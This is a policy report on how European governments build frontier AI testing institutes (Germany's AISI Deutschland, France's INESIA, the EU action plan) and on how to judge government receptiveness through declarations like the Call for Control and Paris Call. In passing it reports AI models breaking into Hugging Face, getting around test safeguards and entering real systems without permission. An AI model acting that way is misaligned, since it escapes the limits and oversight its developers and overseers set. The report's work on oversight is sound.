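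To test a model's cyber skills, an institute typically builds a simulated company network, gives the model the tools a human attacker would have, and records how far it gets without help. Testers repeat the attempt many times because a model may succeed in one run and fail in the next. They may switch off the developer's safeguards to measure what the model can do, then switch them back on to test whether they hold. By comparing successive models in this way, the UK institute found that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete unaided has been doubling over months rather than years. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on this result.

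Unlike a market surveillance authority, the UK institute cannot demand documents or impose fines. Developers let it test unreleased models voluntarily and can stop cooperating. Bitkom argues that they cooperate because they benefit from its expertise. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer and ministers but cannot stop the release. The AI Office can request access to a model, but its purpose is to check compliance with the AI Act.

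The UK institute coordinates the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which national institutes and the AI Office develop common methods for testing frontier models. Two laboratories that test the same model with different tools can reach different conclusions, so a government without its own laboratory needs to know that it can trust the method behind a foreign result.

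### Germany's institute

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to create a national institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany had already endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes in Seoul in May 2024. The council was probably responding to Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that found security flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. The council had met in secret to discuss the model around the beginning of May, according to a Handelsblatt story relayed in osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks*.

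The institute formally opened in Berlin on 31 August under the name AISI Deutschland (dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026)). For now, two existing agencies run it jointly. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles "security", meaning the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which is also Germany's lead regulator under the AI Act, handles "safety", meaning unintended errors. dpa-AFX gives the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour.

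The most worrying frontier risks do not fall clearly on one side of this division. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, it was both a safety failure, because the behaviour was unintended, and a security incident, because the models broke in. It is also unclear which agency would test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. According to the dpa-AFX report, the boundary is not always clear in practice, and the two agencies will probably need a rule for such cases before the next one occurs.

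By late October the institute had little testing to show. The BSI had examined the Hugging Face incident and was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises two government answers to parliamentary questions. The answers also mention up to €250 million for secure AI services, but that money is for a framework contract for AI platforms, not for the institute. On 13 November the Bundestag debated a motion by the opposition Greens to develop the institute into a capable and independent testing body (Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026)). It referred the motion to committee.

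#### How broad the mandate should be

The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more staff and topics. The institute would then also assess the opportunities of AI and pass security findings to companies and civil society. The government has not specified the exact limits of this wider remit.

Bitkom wants the institute to study only the effects of frontier models on national security and sovereignty: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would leave employment, consumer protection, privacy and ethics to others. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and public services, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn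 From Other Countries* in Tech Policy Press.

The narrow mandate looks better, at least to begin with. The broader one would cover more common harms, since far more people will encounter a faulty benefits system than a model that escapes its operators. But Germany already has authorities for privacy and consumer protection, and nobody in its government has been testing frontier models in any depth. With a broad mandate, a new body with a few dozen specialists could easily spend its first years on questions that others can answer.

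Even a narrow mandate must define which models it covers. Pralle and colleagues warn against copying the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, because a specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even though it isn't general-purpose. They also acknowledge that too wide a definition would make the institute divide its attention among too many models.

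#### Keeping the institute apart from the regulators

The BSI describes the institute as non-regulatory, but both agencies that founded it have enforcement powers. A developer that shows the institute an unreleased model may fear that the Federal Network Agency will use what it learns to ask the Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should give the two agencies only general findings about frontier risks and keep confidential information about particular developers to itself.

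That is hard to arrange while the institute consists of the two agencies' own staff. It also has a drawback, because the BSI would have to warn hospitals and utilities about a flaw a model had found. A workable rule might let the institute pass on technical details needed for defence but bar their use in enforcement.

#### The case for a limited company

In a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the German federal government. The nonprofit centre Kira proposes the same form in its lobby register entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The precedent is SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk innovation projects and has had its own statute, the SPRIND Act, since 2023.

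The main argument is about pay. Federally funded bodies in Germany may not normally pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, but the SPRIND Act lets the company decide on exceptions itself where there are compelling reasons. Pralle and colleagues cite a 45% rise in pay for AI safety specialists since 2023. Few people doubt that AI companies pay much more than a German ministry, but the figure is weak evidence of how much more, because it comes from a payroll company and doesn't include salary levels.

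The second argument is that research priorities in this field can change within months, while public money normally comes in annual instalments for set purposes. SPRIND can carry 30% of its federal allocation into later years and move it between approved purposes. The government would keep control because, as sole shareholder, it would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have full rights to information.

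Most of these freedoms, however, come from the statute, as Pralle and colleagues acknowledge. The government founded SPRIND as a company in 2019, about four years before the Act gave it these freedoms. Even under the same rules, an institute with €75 million a year could carry over only €22.5 million. Germany has also given similar budget flexibility to some research institutions outside the universities, so an institute need not be a company to get it. The UK institute pays more than the rest of the civil service while remaining part of a ministry, but Pralle and colleagues consider it an open question whether German public law would allow the same.

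SPRIND is also an imperfect precedent because it funds inventors, whereas the institute would advise the National Security Council and might need intelligence material. Bitkom, which also favours setting up the institute as a company, says it would need a legal basis for access to classified information.

The strongest remaining reason for a company is distance from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. A separate employer with its own computers and files can more credibly promise developers that regulators will not read those files. Bitkom proposes to found the company quickly by cabinet decision and to add a law that exempts it from the pay rule. The case for a company is reasonable if parliament passes that law at about the same time. If the law came much later, the first director would have to recruit the founding team under the ordinary pay limits, just when good salaries matter most.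 In July the government said it could not yet give details of the permanent legal form.

#### Money and location

German funding proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Bitkom suggests at least €100 million in total for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. It would release the money in stages as the institute hires people of sufficient standing, which would reduce the risk of paying for an expensive institute that lacks experts.

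Berlin is the institute's seat for the first phase only. Saarland wants the permanent institute in Saarbrücken, home to the AI research centre DFKI and the information security centre CISPA, and Saarland's premier offered to cover the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the Bundestag have promoted Dresden and Darmstadt. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will brief ministries at short notice and sometimes on classified matters. Their argument is sound as long as advising the government remains the institute's main task, though regional politics may well lead to a different choice.

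### France's INESIA

The French government announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. INESIA joins four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory;
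- PEReN, a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprises. The government did not create a new legal entity for it. INESIA does not appear to have a published overall budget, and its four members presumably bear much of its cost, so its spending is hard to compare with the UK institute's.

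INESIA resembles the first phase of the German institute, in which existing agencies also supply the specialists. France draws on a broader mix of organisations, including a research institute and a testing laboratory as well as a cyber agency. It also placed the work close to the prime minister's security staff from the start. But INESIA's specialists remain employees of four organisations with different priorities, and a developer may be unsure who will see its confidential information.

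INESIA's published technical work includes France's part in the international network's 2025 joint exercise on testing AI agents. It is therefore hard to tell from public evidence how well France could evaluate an unreleased frontier model on its own. By comparison, the UK institute has published in *Science* and at the leading AI conferences, according to Bitkom.

### Which other states have an institute

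Governments often announce an institute long before it can test anything, so a researcher should find out whether a country has proposed, funded or founded one. These stages don't always come in that order. Germany opened its institute before settling the long-term funding.

| Body | Proposed | Funded | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA (France) | Yes | Probably through its members' budgets | January 2025 |
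| AISI Deutschland | Yes | Existing agencies for now; long-term budget open | August 2026 |
| EU evaluation capacity | July 2026 | Call for applicants still to come | Planned for 2027 |

Bitkom's June 2026 list of countries with an institute has nine entries, and France is the only EU member state among them. This suggests that the Netherlands, Spain, Ireland, Italy, Sweden and Finland had not founded institutes by then. However, the list comes from an industry association and may be incomplete, and it would not include proposals that a ministry or parliament was still discussing.

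Several member states have bodies that outsiders could mistake for an institute that tests frontier models, such as Spain's AESIA and Ireland's planned National AI Office, which deal with the AI Act. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency and Finland's Traficom come closer, but having cyber specialists does not mean they can evaluate frontier models. Italy also endorsed the Seoul statement in 2024, so a researcher in Rome can ask what the government has done about it, as people in Berlin did for two years.

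Researchers can check any other country's body by asking for the legal decision that created it, its line in the state budget, the name of its technical director and an example of a model it has tested. A body that can supply only the legal decision may do little actual work.

### Who in Europe could test Claude Mythos

The Mythos release showed European governments how little they could find out about the model on their own. According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. The institute tested the model's cyber capabilities and published the results.

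The German government at first had no access, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. dpa-AFX does not say whether Anthropic had refused a formal request or Germany had not been included. By late October, as described above, the BSI was still only talking to the company.

Bloomberg reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to receive access to the model. When The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* appeared in June, ENISA had not been able to comment on the report despite repeated requests over several days. These accounts do not confirm that ENISA had access, and they do not name any national agency in the EU that had obtained the model.

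In reports, "access" to a model can mean different things. An institute may examine a model before release to find out how dangerous it is. A cyber agency or power company may use a released model to find flaws in its own software. Any of these bodies may instead receive only the test results. Each arrangement requires a different agreement with the developer, so a government that says it has asked for access should be able to say which it wants.

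Developers have reason to restrict access to a model that finds flaws at scale, because attackers could use it and each additional organisation with access might leak or misuse it. The European Commission accepts that safety can justify such restrictions but objects that developers often do not explain how they choose who gets access. It worries that this leaves European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure waiting for access while others repair their systems.

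On 2 November, Germany's AI task force presented a plan to secure access to the world's leading models, work more closely with France and Canada, and strengthen European alternatives (dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026)).

### What the EU action plan offers

The European Commission published its action plan on 7 July 2026. Three of its measures concern the testing of models and access to them:

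| Measure | Purpose | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Assess the dangers of models and whether developers' safeguards work | 2027 |
| Blueprint for structured access | Set out who in Europe should get access to models with advanced cyber skills, and how | End of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | Try out AI tools for cyber defence in realistic conditions | End of 2026 |

The planned evaluation capacity comes closest to a European security institute. The Commission will launch a call to establish it. It must cover cybersecurity and may cover other dangers, such as those from biotechnology. It would serve as an independent evaluator under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and support the AI Office's supervision. Most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission considers this an urgent problem, but it planned the capacity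 for 2027, a year after Mythos.

The blueprint is guidance and will create no new obligations for developers. It is supposed to contain criteria for different kinds of users, such as national authorities, hospitals or security researchers, and the security conditions they must meet. It should also set out what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign government withdrew access. The Commission will also explore joint purchasing. Developers can still choose their own partners, but they will have to justify their choices to governments that can cite a published European standard.

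ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will run the testing platform, where countries can safely try the model on simulated power grids or hospital networks before using it on real ones. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform does not help countries without access to the model.

Other parts of the plan are more immediately useful to a country without access. The Commission urges organisations to use existing open models to find flaws, and lets governments draw on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms, for scanning. It also plans a campaign to help the volunteers and companies that maintain critical open-source software. The Commission recognises that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, and agencies can install repairs faster without Mythos.

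### One institute per country, a few strong ones or a joint one

If every member state built an institute on the scale Bitkom proposes for Germany, the 27 institutes would together cost about €2 billion a year. They would also compete for the same small group of specialists. A developer reluctant to share an unreleased model with one European government is unlikely to share it with 27, each with its own computers and security rules. In the German debate, Kevin Baum of CERTAIN warned against adding to fragmentation by simply building another centre, and his warning applies even more to Europe as a whole.

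A few strong institutes would ease these problems. France and Germany could each test models in depth, share the work and give results to smaller countries. But the smaller countries would then depend on France and Germany much as Germany now depends on the UK. An institute may not be free to pass on what a developer told it in confidence, and governments tend to withhold findings that their intelligence services want to use.

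A joint EU body would give developers one body to deal with and give Malta the same test results as Germany. It could draw on a larger budget and on the AI Office's legal powers. Those powers may make developers more guarded, since the body's findings would inform the regulator. National security is a more serious obstacle. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union market, whereas a government needs to know how exposed its own country is. The EU body would not normally know which old software runs a country's water supply, and a government may not want to tell it.

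These arguments favour a division of labour in which a few national institutes and the EU body run the expensive tests, while every other country keeps a small team that can read the results, question the methods and apply them to national systems. The UK institute spends roughly €300,000 a year per employee, so a team of ten would cost about €3 million a year. Most member states could afford that, but such a team could not replace a full institute and would need partners willing to share their results. A full institute still makes sense for a large country that wants to advise its own security council on unreleased models.

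### Decisions for a government that starts one

The institute's mandate should be settled first because it determines which people the institute needs and what developers can expect from it. The founding decision should specify which risks and models the institute covers and who receives its findings, and state that it has no enforcement powers. Bitkom suggests regular reports to the chancellery and the digital, interior and defence ministries, with one ministry in the lead so that decisions do not stall.

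A government that most needs speed can start an institute within an existing agency, as France and Germany did. Before making the arrangement permanent, it needs to check whether the institute's legal form allows competitive pay, quick hiring, access to classified material and separation from regulators. The answer will vary with national law. For example, a limited company may bring few benefits where ministries can already offer special contracts.

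**Pay and first appointments.** Bitkom would start by hiring a technical director with an international reputation, because good researchers tend to join people they respect. The government should settle the director's salary and hiring powers before the search begins. It should also expect even generous public salaries to stay below those of AI companies, so the institute will have to attract people with the work itself and access to unreleased models.

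**Secure computing.** Testers need enough computing power to run many attempts, and an environment that the model cannot leave. The July incidents show that containing a model is difficult even for the companies that build them. A small country can rent capacity or use the EU's planned platform for some of the work, but the developer will want to know who can see its data. Some institutes accept help from industry. Nvidia agreed in October to provide the UK institute with extra computing capacity for testing AI agents (trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*). A government that accepts such help should publish the terms, because Nvidia sells chips to the developers whose models the institute tests.

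Talks with developers about access to their models can begin early, but the institute will have little to offer until it has experts and a secure place to work. An access agreement should state how long before release the testers get the model, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and what they may publish. It should also let the institute warn the national cyber agency when testers find a flaw in software that a hospital or ministry uses.

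Agreements with other institutes need similar detail. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments promise to exchange expertise, align research priorities and share best practice on evaluation, but not to share results about particular models. If the UK institute found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the statement alone would not oblige it to tell the German government, so a government that wants such warnings has to negotiate for them separately.

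## Judging how receptive a government is

A government is receptive to concerns about frontier AI to the extent that it gives something up to reduce the risk. Speeches may not reveal this, since a government about to fund a testing team may give the same one as a government that only wants to appear concerned. The table lists five kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that requires a government to give up the least.

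| Evidence | What it costs the government | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Some of a minister's time | Speeches, press releases |
| Signatures | A public position that others can hold it to | The published list of signatories, with its date |
| Staff and money | Posts and funds that other ministries wanted | Budget lines, job advertisements |
| Positions in negotiations | Goodwill, and concessions on other subjects | Council documents, answers to parliament |
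| Binding rules | Lasting limits on companies and on its own freedom to act | The official gazette |

The order is a rule of thumb, since a ministry may find it harder to sign a text that an ally opposes than to commission a small study. A government may also be interested in the risks without being open to outside researchers. For example, a cyber agency with good specialists of its own may care a great deal about the risks and still not need a briefing.

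### Why cheap signals mislead

An action is good evidence that a government takes frontier AI risk seriously if governments that don't would find it too expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all governments are serious about the risk, and that 90% of the serious ones and 60% of the others would sign a declaration. A signature then raises the chance that a government is serious from 50% to only 60%. If 60% of the serious governments but only 10% of the others would pay for a testing team, paying for one raises the chance from 50% to about 86%.

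With the same invented numbers, a government that declines to sign has only a 20% chance of being serious, so a refusal can be more informative than a signature. But that inference holds only if someone asked the government to sign and it had time to decide, and outsiders often don't know whether that happened.

Whether a government signs a popular declaration can reveal little about how receptive it is, as the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025 shows. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that 61 countries signed the final text, including China, India, Germany and the Czech Republic, while the United States and Britain did not. Governments with such different policies can sign the same text only if it commits them to little. Britain refused to sign even though it already had the best-known AI security institute in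 the world.

Government actions that take substantial resources can also be misleading signs of receptiveness. EU law requires every member state to appoint AI Act regulators, so a government that has done so may simply be well organised. A new testing institute is better evidence because no law requires it, though a government may want one mainly to protect its own networks or support its AI industry.

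### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, the day before the UN General Assembly's general debate began. The text mentions recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. As published in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it makes three requests:

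- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

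The launch text has 22 signatories, including leaders of eight EU member states (Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain) and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They represent 20 countries and the Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The signatories from outside the EU include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore.

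Signing committed these governments to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. Most of the work would also fall to others, since companies would arrange the tests and the UN's members would together explore the new institution. The request for common standards and shared incident reports is the one most directly aimed at changing what signatories themselves do. A researcher can follow up by asking a signatory which incidents it would report, to whom, and whether it has reported any yet.

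However, a European government that relies on American models and American defence took at least a small diplomatic risk by signing the Call. Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) observes that the institution proposed in the Call sounds much like one. Neither the United States nor China signed, though China supports a role for the UN.

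The heads of government of Finland and Norway also initiated a virtual meeting on the control of frontier AI on 28 October, five weeks after the launch. Organising a second meeting takes staff time and makes the subject harder to drop, so it is better evidence of Finland's interest than the original signature.

#### Who joined after the launch

Austria was not on the launch list, but its chancellery said it had joined, according to krone.at's *KI-Regulierung*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission in the version the Dutch government released on 22 September. That is one more country than at launch, which fits Austria's claim. Other reports still gave the original figure of 22 leaders.

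Austria also took part in the October meeting. Its state secretary for digital affairs, Alexander Pröll, proposed a UN centre for AI cooperation in Vienna that could provide expertise on model evaluation and standards (OTS's *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton begrüßt Österreichs Vorstoß für KI-Zentrum in Wien* (2026)). The proposal goes further than a signature, but a UN centre would bring Vienna jobs and prestige. A budget for the centre would be better evidence that Austria is concerned about the risks. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*, Pröll had also recently been assigned to write a new national AI strategy, so Austria's position may still be open.

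Krone.at, Stanciuc and Hindustan Times all list France among the countries that had not signed the Call for Control in the first days. The Paris Call, which France published in November, later praised the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for cooperation. This shows that the French government approves of the Call for Control, but not that it has signed. Because the Call for Control remains open for signature, it is safest to check the current list of signatories and give its date, or to ask the foreign ministry.

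#### The objection that governments should enforce existing law

The Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch called the Call too hesitant. Its managing director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to prevent harm but said that politicians misunderstand the problem, because they are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carry on as before. He says the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing EU law and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He believes that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

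Supporters of the Call can answer that existing law is too limited. Kenya and Singapore cannot use the AI Act, and it does not cover testing before release, which is when the July incidents happened. Its maximum fine for model developers is 3% of turnover, which would exceed €1 billion only for a company with turnover above about €33 billion. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the initiators' reasons. Stubb says that countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation is the right choice. Støre says that managing the risks requires political action.

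The two approaches are compatible because a government can enforce the law while it negotiates. Spielkamp's criticism applies most strongly to von der Leyen, because the Commission had held enforcement powers over model developers for seven weeks when she signed. The national leaders who signed can fairly be judged by whether their governments support the 38 extra posts that the Commission wants for the AI Office, lend it staff and finish setting up their own regulators. AlgorithmWatch has a good argument against any signatory whose government does none of these things.

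### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a video meeting on 9 November 2026 with about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published in full as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It is more detailed than the Call for Control, and companies as well as governments signed it.

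**Evaluation.** The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

**Responsibility.** Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

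**Incident alerts.** All signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The signatory governments' choice of verbs shows how firm each promise is. They "commit" to whistleblower channels but only "recognize the need" for clear liability laws. They see value in stronger arrangements for sharing incident reports and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The whistleblower promise is the easiest to check, because a government either has such a channel or does not. Anyone in contact with the Finnish, French or Dutch government could ask when its channel will open.

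The Paris Call contains no timetable and no sanctions. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports the same of the French presidency's communiqué. A government could therefore break its promise to contribute to the repository without missing a deadline or facing a sanction. Signing the Paris Call still commits a government to somewhat more than signing the Call for Control, because its promises are specific enough for others to notice if nothing happens.

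#### Conflicting lists of signatories

Two governments published different lists:

| | Dutch government | Canadian prime minister's office |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Nine, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | The same nine and Sakana AI |
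| Civil society | None listed | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

The Canadian list comes from Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The news site Arab48 also names six signatory states and says that Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting. These three may have signed a little later, since the text stayed open and Canada said it would keep updating the list, or Dutch officials may have counted everyone who attended. Both lists name the same three EU member states: Finland, France and the Netherlands.

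Germany is on neither list, although it had signed the Call for Control. Arab48 does not name its leader among the participants, so Germany's absence from the lists is weak evidence of its position. Macron may not have invited him, or a scheduling conflict may have kept him away. Arab48 also reports that the EU had no official representative at the meeting, while the United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

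#### How France's emphasis changed

At the February 2025 summit, Macron mainly promoted investment. He announced that France wanted to invest €109 billion in AI over the following years, in areas such as education, research and data centres. He also spoke of safe use, personal data and the need for trust in AI, according to Aktuálně.cz. By November 2026 he was asking developers for independent evaluation and a way to shut down their models. The text his office published, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), puts safety first and makes it a condition for wider use.

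France has added safety to its policy without giving up its earlier aim. Four days after the Paris Call, Macron urged EU leaders to invest more, decide faster and give European AI companies their first large contracts. He will probably find an argument for safe adoption more persuasive than one for holding back French developers.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

The leaders of the 27 member states held their first strategic discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Nobody expected a major decision from it. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, joined the session on competitiveness, and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined the one on society and safety.

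The first session dealt with Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The preparatory note listed computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Leaders discussed how to raise public and private money, supply enough clean energy, and get companies and public administrations to use AI sooner. European Council President António Costa said afterwards that Europe needed substantial extra funding, particularly from the next long-term EU budget.

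The session on society covered fundamental rights, children, elections, concentrated market power and cybersecurity. Von der Leyen had said beforehand that leaders would also discuss whether AI could escape control (Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*). InfoCom reports that the leaders discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. Costa called clear oversight a condition for public trust and said the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape standards in the G7, the G20 and the UN.

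Estonia and Finland made the most specific request on safety. They asked the EU to set up a common arrangement to "respond to serious incidents" involving AI, according to an AFP report in Boursorama (2026). Both also stressed AI's benefits, and the Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, said Europe should invest in the technology and not shy away from it. AFP does not describe how the arrangement would work.

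The request addresses a gap in the AI Act, whose rules on incident reports do not specify who would lead a joint response if one model caused trouble in ten countries at once. Naming this gap showed that someone on the two governments' staff had worked on the problem, and it gave other governments something to support or oppose, which a general statement of concern does not do.

The discussion in Dublin was much more specific about money than about safety. Von der Leyen said that "tech sovereignty" would require at least €500 billion of investment and promised a financing proposal for the next summit, at the end of November. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that she also mentioned around €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres. The published accounts give no comparable sum or date for incident response or model testing.

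The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. A Social Summit later that year will focus mainly on AI's effects on society. It is unclear from the accounts whether the Estonian and Finnish proposal will be on the February agenda. If another government supports the proposal in writing before then, that would be a better sign of interest than anything it said in Dublin.

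### Positions on the Digital Omnibus and on enforcement

The Digital Omnibus was a more consequential choice for governments than the Call for Control because they had to vote on binding law. Its postponement of the high-risk rules does not prove that governments had lost interest in AI risk, since at least one government must have voted for it and then signed the Call two months later. The eight EU states whose leaders signed the Call at launch have about 38% of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council, yet the Digital Omnibus passed in July.

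The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties of frontier developers. A government could therefore want more time for the high-risk rules and stricter supervision of frontier models, or the reverse, without contradicting itself.

A government's written comments are more informative than its final vote, because a minister votes on the compromise as a whole. Twenty-one governments sent the Council comments on the February 2026 draft. Comments on Article 75 and on the AI Office's powers and resources are better evidence of a country's view of frontier AI than comments on dates for high-risk products. The other six governments may have been satisfied with the draft or had nobody free to write. National parliaments can sometimes provide the missing information, because ministers often have to explain their negotiating position to a committee.

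A government's positions on enforcement can also look inconsistent when they are not. Estonia signed the Call for Control and asked for a common response to incidents, but it has been slow to set up a national AI supervisor, and its minister would prefer a single supervisor for the whole EU. A researcher who asked only about the national supervisor would misjudge how receptive Estonia is.

Governments can also resist rules on frontier models directly, as France, Germany and Italy did in the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act. France and Germany have since created testing institutes. A negotiating position can therefore become outdated within three years, so any record of it should name the government and minister that held it.

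### How to use surveys of public concern

Public opinion shows what pressure a government is under but not what it intends to do. If voters worry about AI, a minister may find it easier to fund a testing institute, or may offer them a quick ban on deepfakes instead. Surveys are most useful for choosing examples that a politician can repeat in public.

The wording of a survey question matters a great deal. Many people who say they worry about AI are probably thinking of jobs, fraud or their children's schoolwork, so a high figure does not show concern about loss of control. Comparing countries requires asking the same question in each at about the same time. The Commission's Eurobarometer surveys normally cover all 27 member states and publish results by country. Surveys conducted before July 2026 do not reflect any effect of the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere on people's views.

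A country that uses AI widely may still take its risks seriously, because a country that depends heavily on a technology has more to lose when it fails. Finland has done more than any other EU member state to promote international control of frontier models. According to von der Leyen's figures, 66% of Finnish businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 37% across the EU.

### Five governments compared

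The table compares Finland, Germany, France, Poland and Hungary on the same indicators. The last row uses the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 tracker and, for Hungary, the Commission's November count.

| | Finland | Germany | France | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Call for Control at launch | Yes, and initiated it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed the Paris Call | Yes | No | Yes, and convened it | No | No |
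| Reported request on AI in Dublin | Common response to incidents | None reported | More investment, faster decisions | None reported | None reported |
| Institute that tests frontier models | None known | Since August 2026 | Since January 2025 | None known | None known |
| AI Act authorities | Law in force since January 2026 | Bill before parliament | Incomplete | Bill passed by the lower house | Decree of 2025, but no authority by the Commission's count |

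**Finland** has the most consistent record. Its leaders initiated one declaration, signed another and made a specific proposal to the EU, and its parliament passed the AI Act law only five months late. The table lists no money for frontier AI, so the natural next question for the Finnish government is whether it will pay for a few people who can assess test results from abroad.

**Germany** signed only one of the two declarations, but it has opened an institute and drawn up a plan to gain access to the leading models. Judged by staff and money, it ranks above Finland, even though the institute's long-term budget is still undecided. An election and a long consultation held up the AI Act bill, so the delay is weak evidence of how interested the government is in frontier AI.

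**France** had a testing institute before any other member state and later organised its own declaration, but it is absent from the Call for Control. Judged by that document alone, it would seem no more receptive than Hungary. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative, or it may have objected to something in the text. It has not explained its absence in any of these documents.

**Poland** is the hardest of the five to judge. It signed neither declaration at first, but it plans to create a new AI commission rather than use an existing regulator, which suggests some willingness to spend. However, the commission will mostly deal with products. There is little evidence on frontier AI, so Poland's receptiveness is better described as unknown than as low.

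**Hungary** has the weakest record in every row, and its 2025 Pride surveillance law suggests that the government did not treat the AI Act as a limit on its conduct. But a government can ignore rules on surveillance and still worry that a foreign AI model could attack its electricity network.

A country with a poor record can still be worth engaging, because ministers who have never had frontier risk explained well may change their minds more easily than ministers who have already adopted a policy. Each entry in a comparison of countries should therefore carry a date and distinguish "no" from "not known".

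### Do governments without a regulator care less about frontier AI?

None of the six states that had no AI Act authority in the Commission's November 2026 count had signed the Call for Control at launch. This suggests, but does not prove, that the governments that neglect the AI Act are the same ones that ignore frontier risk.

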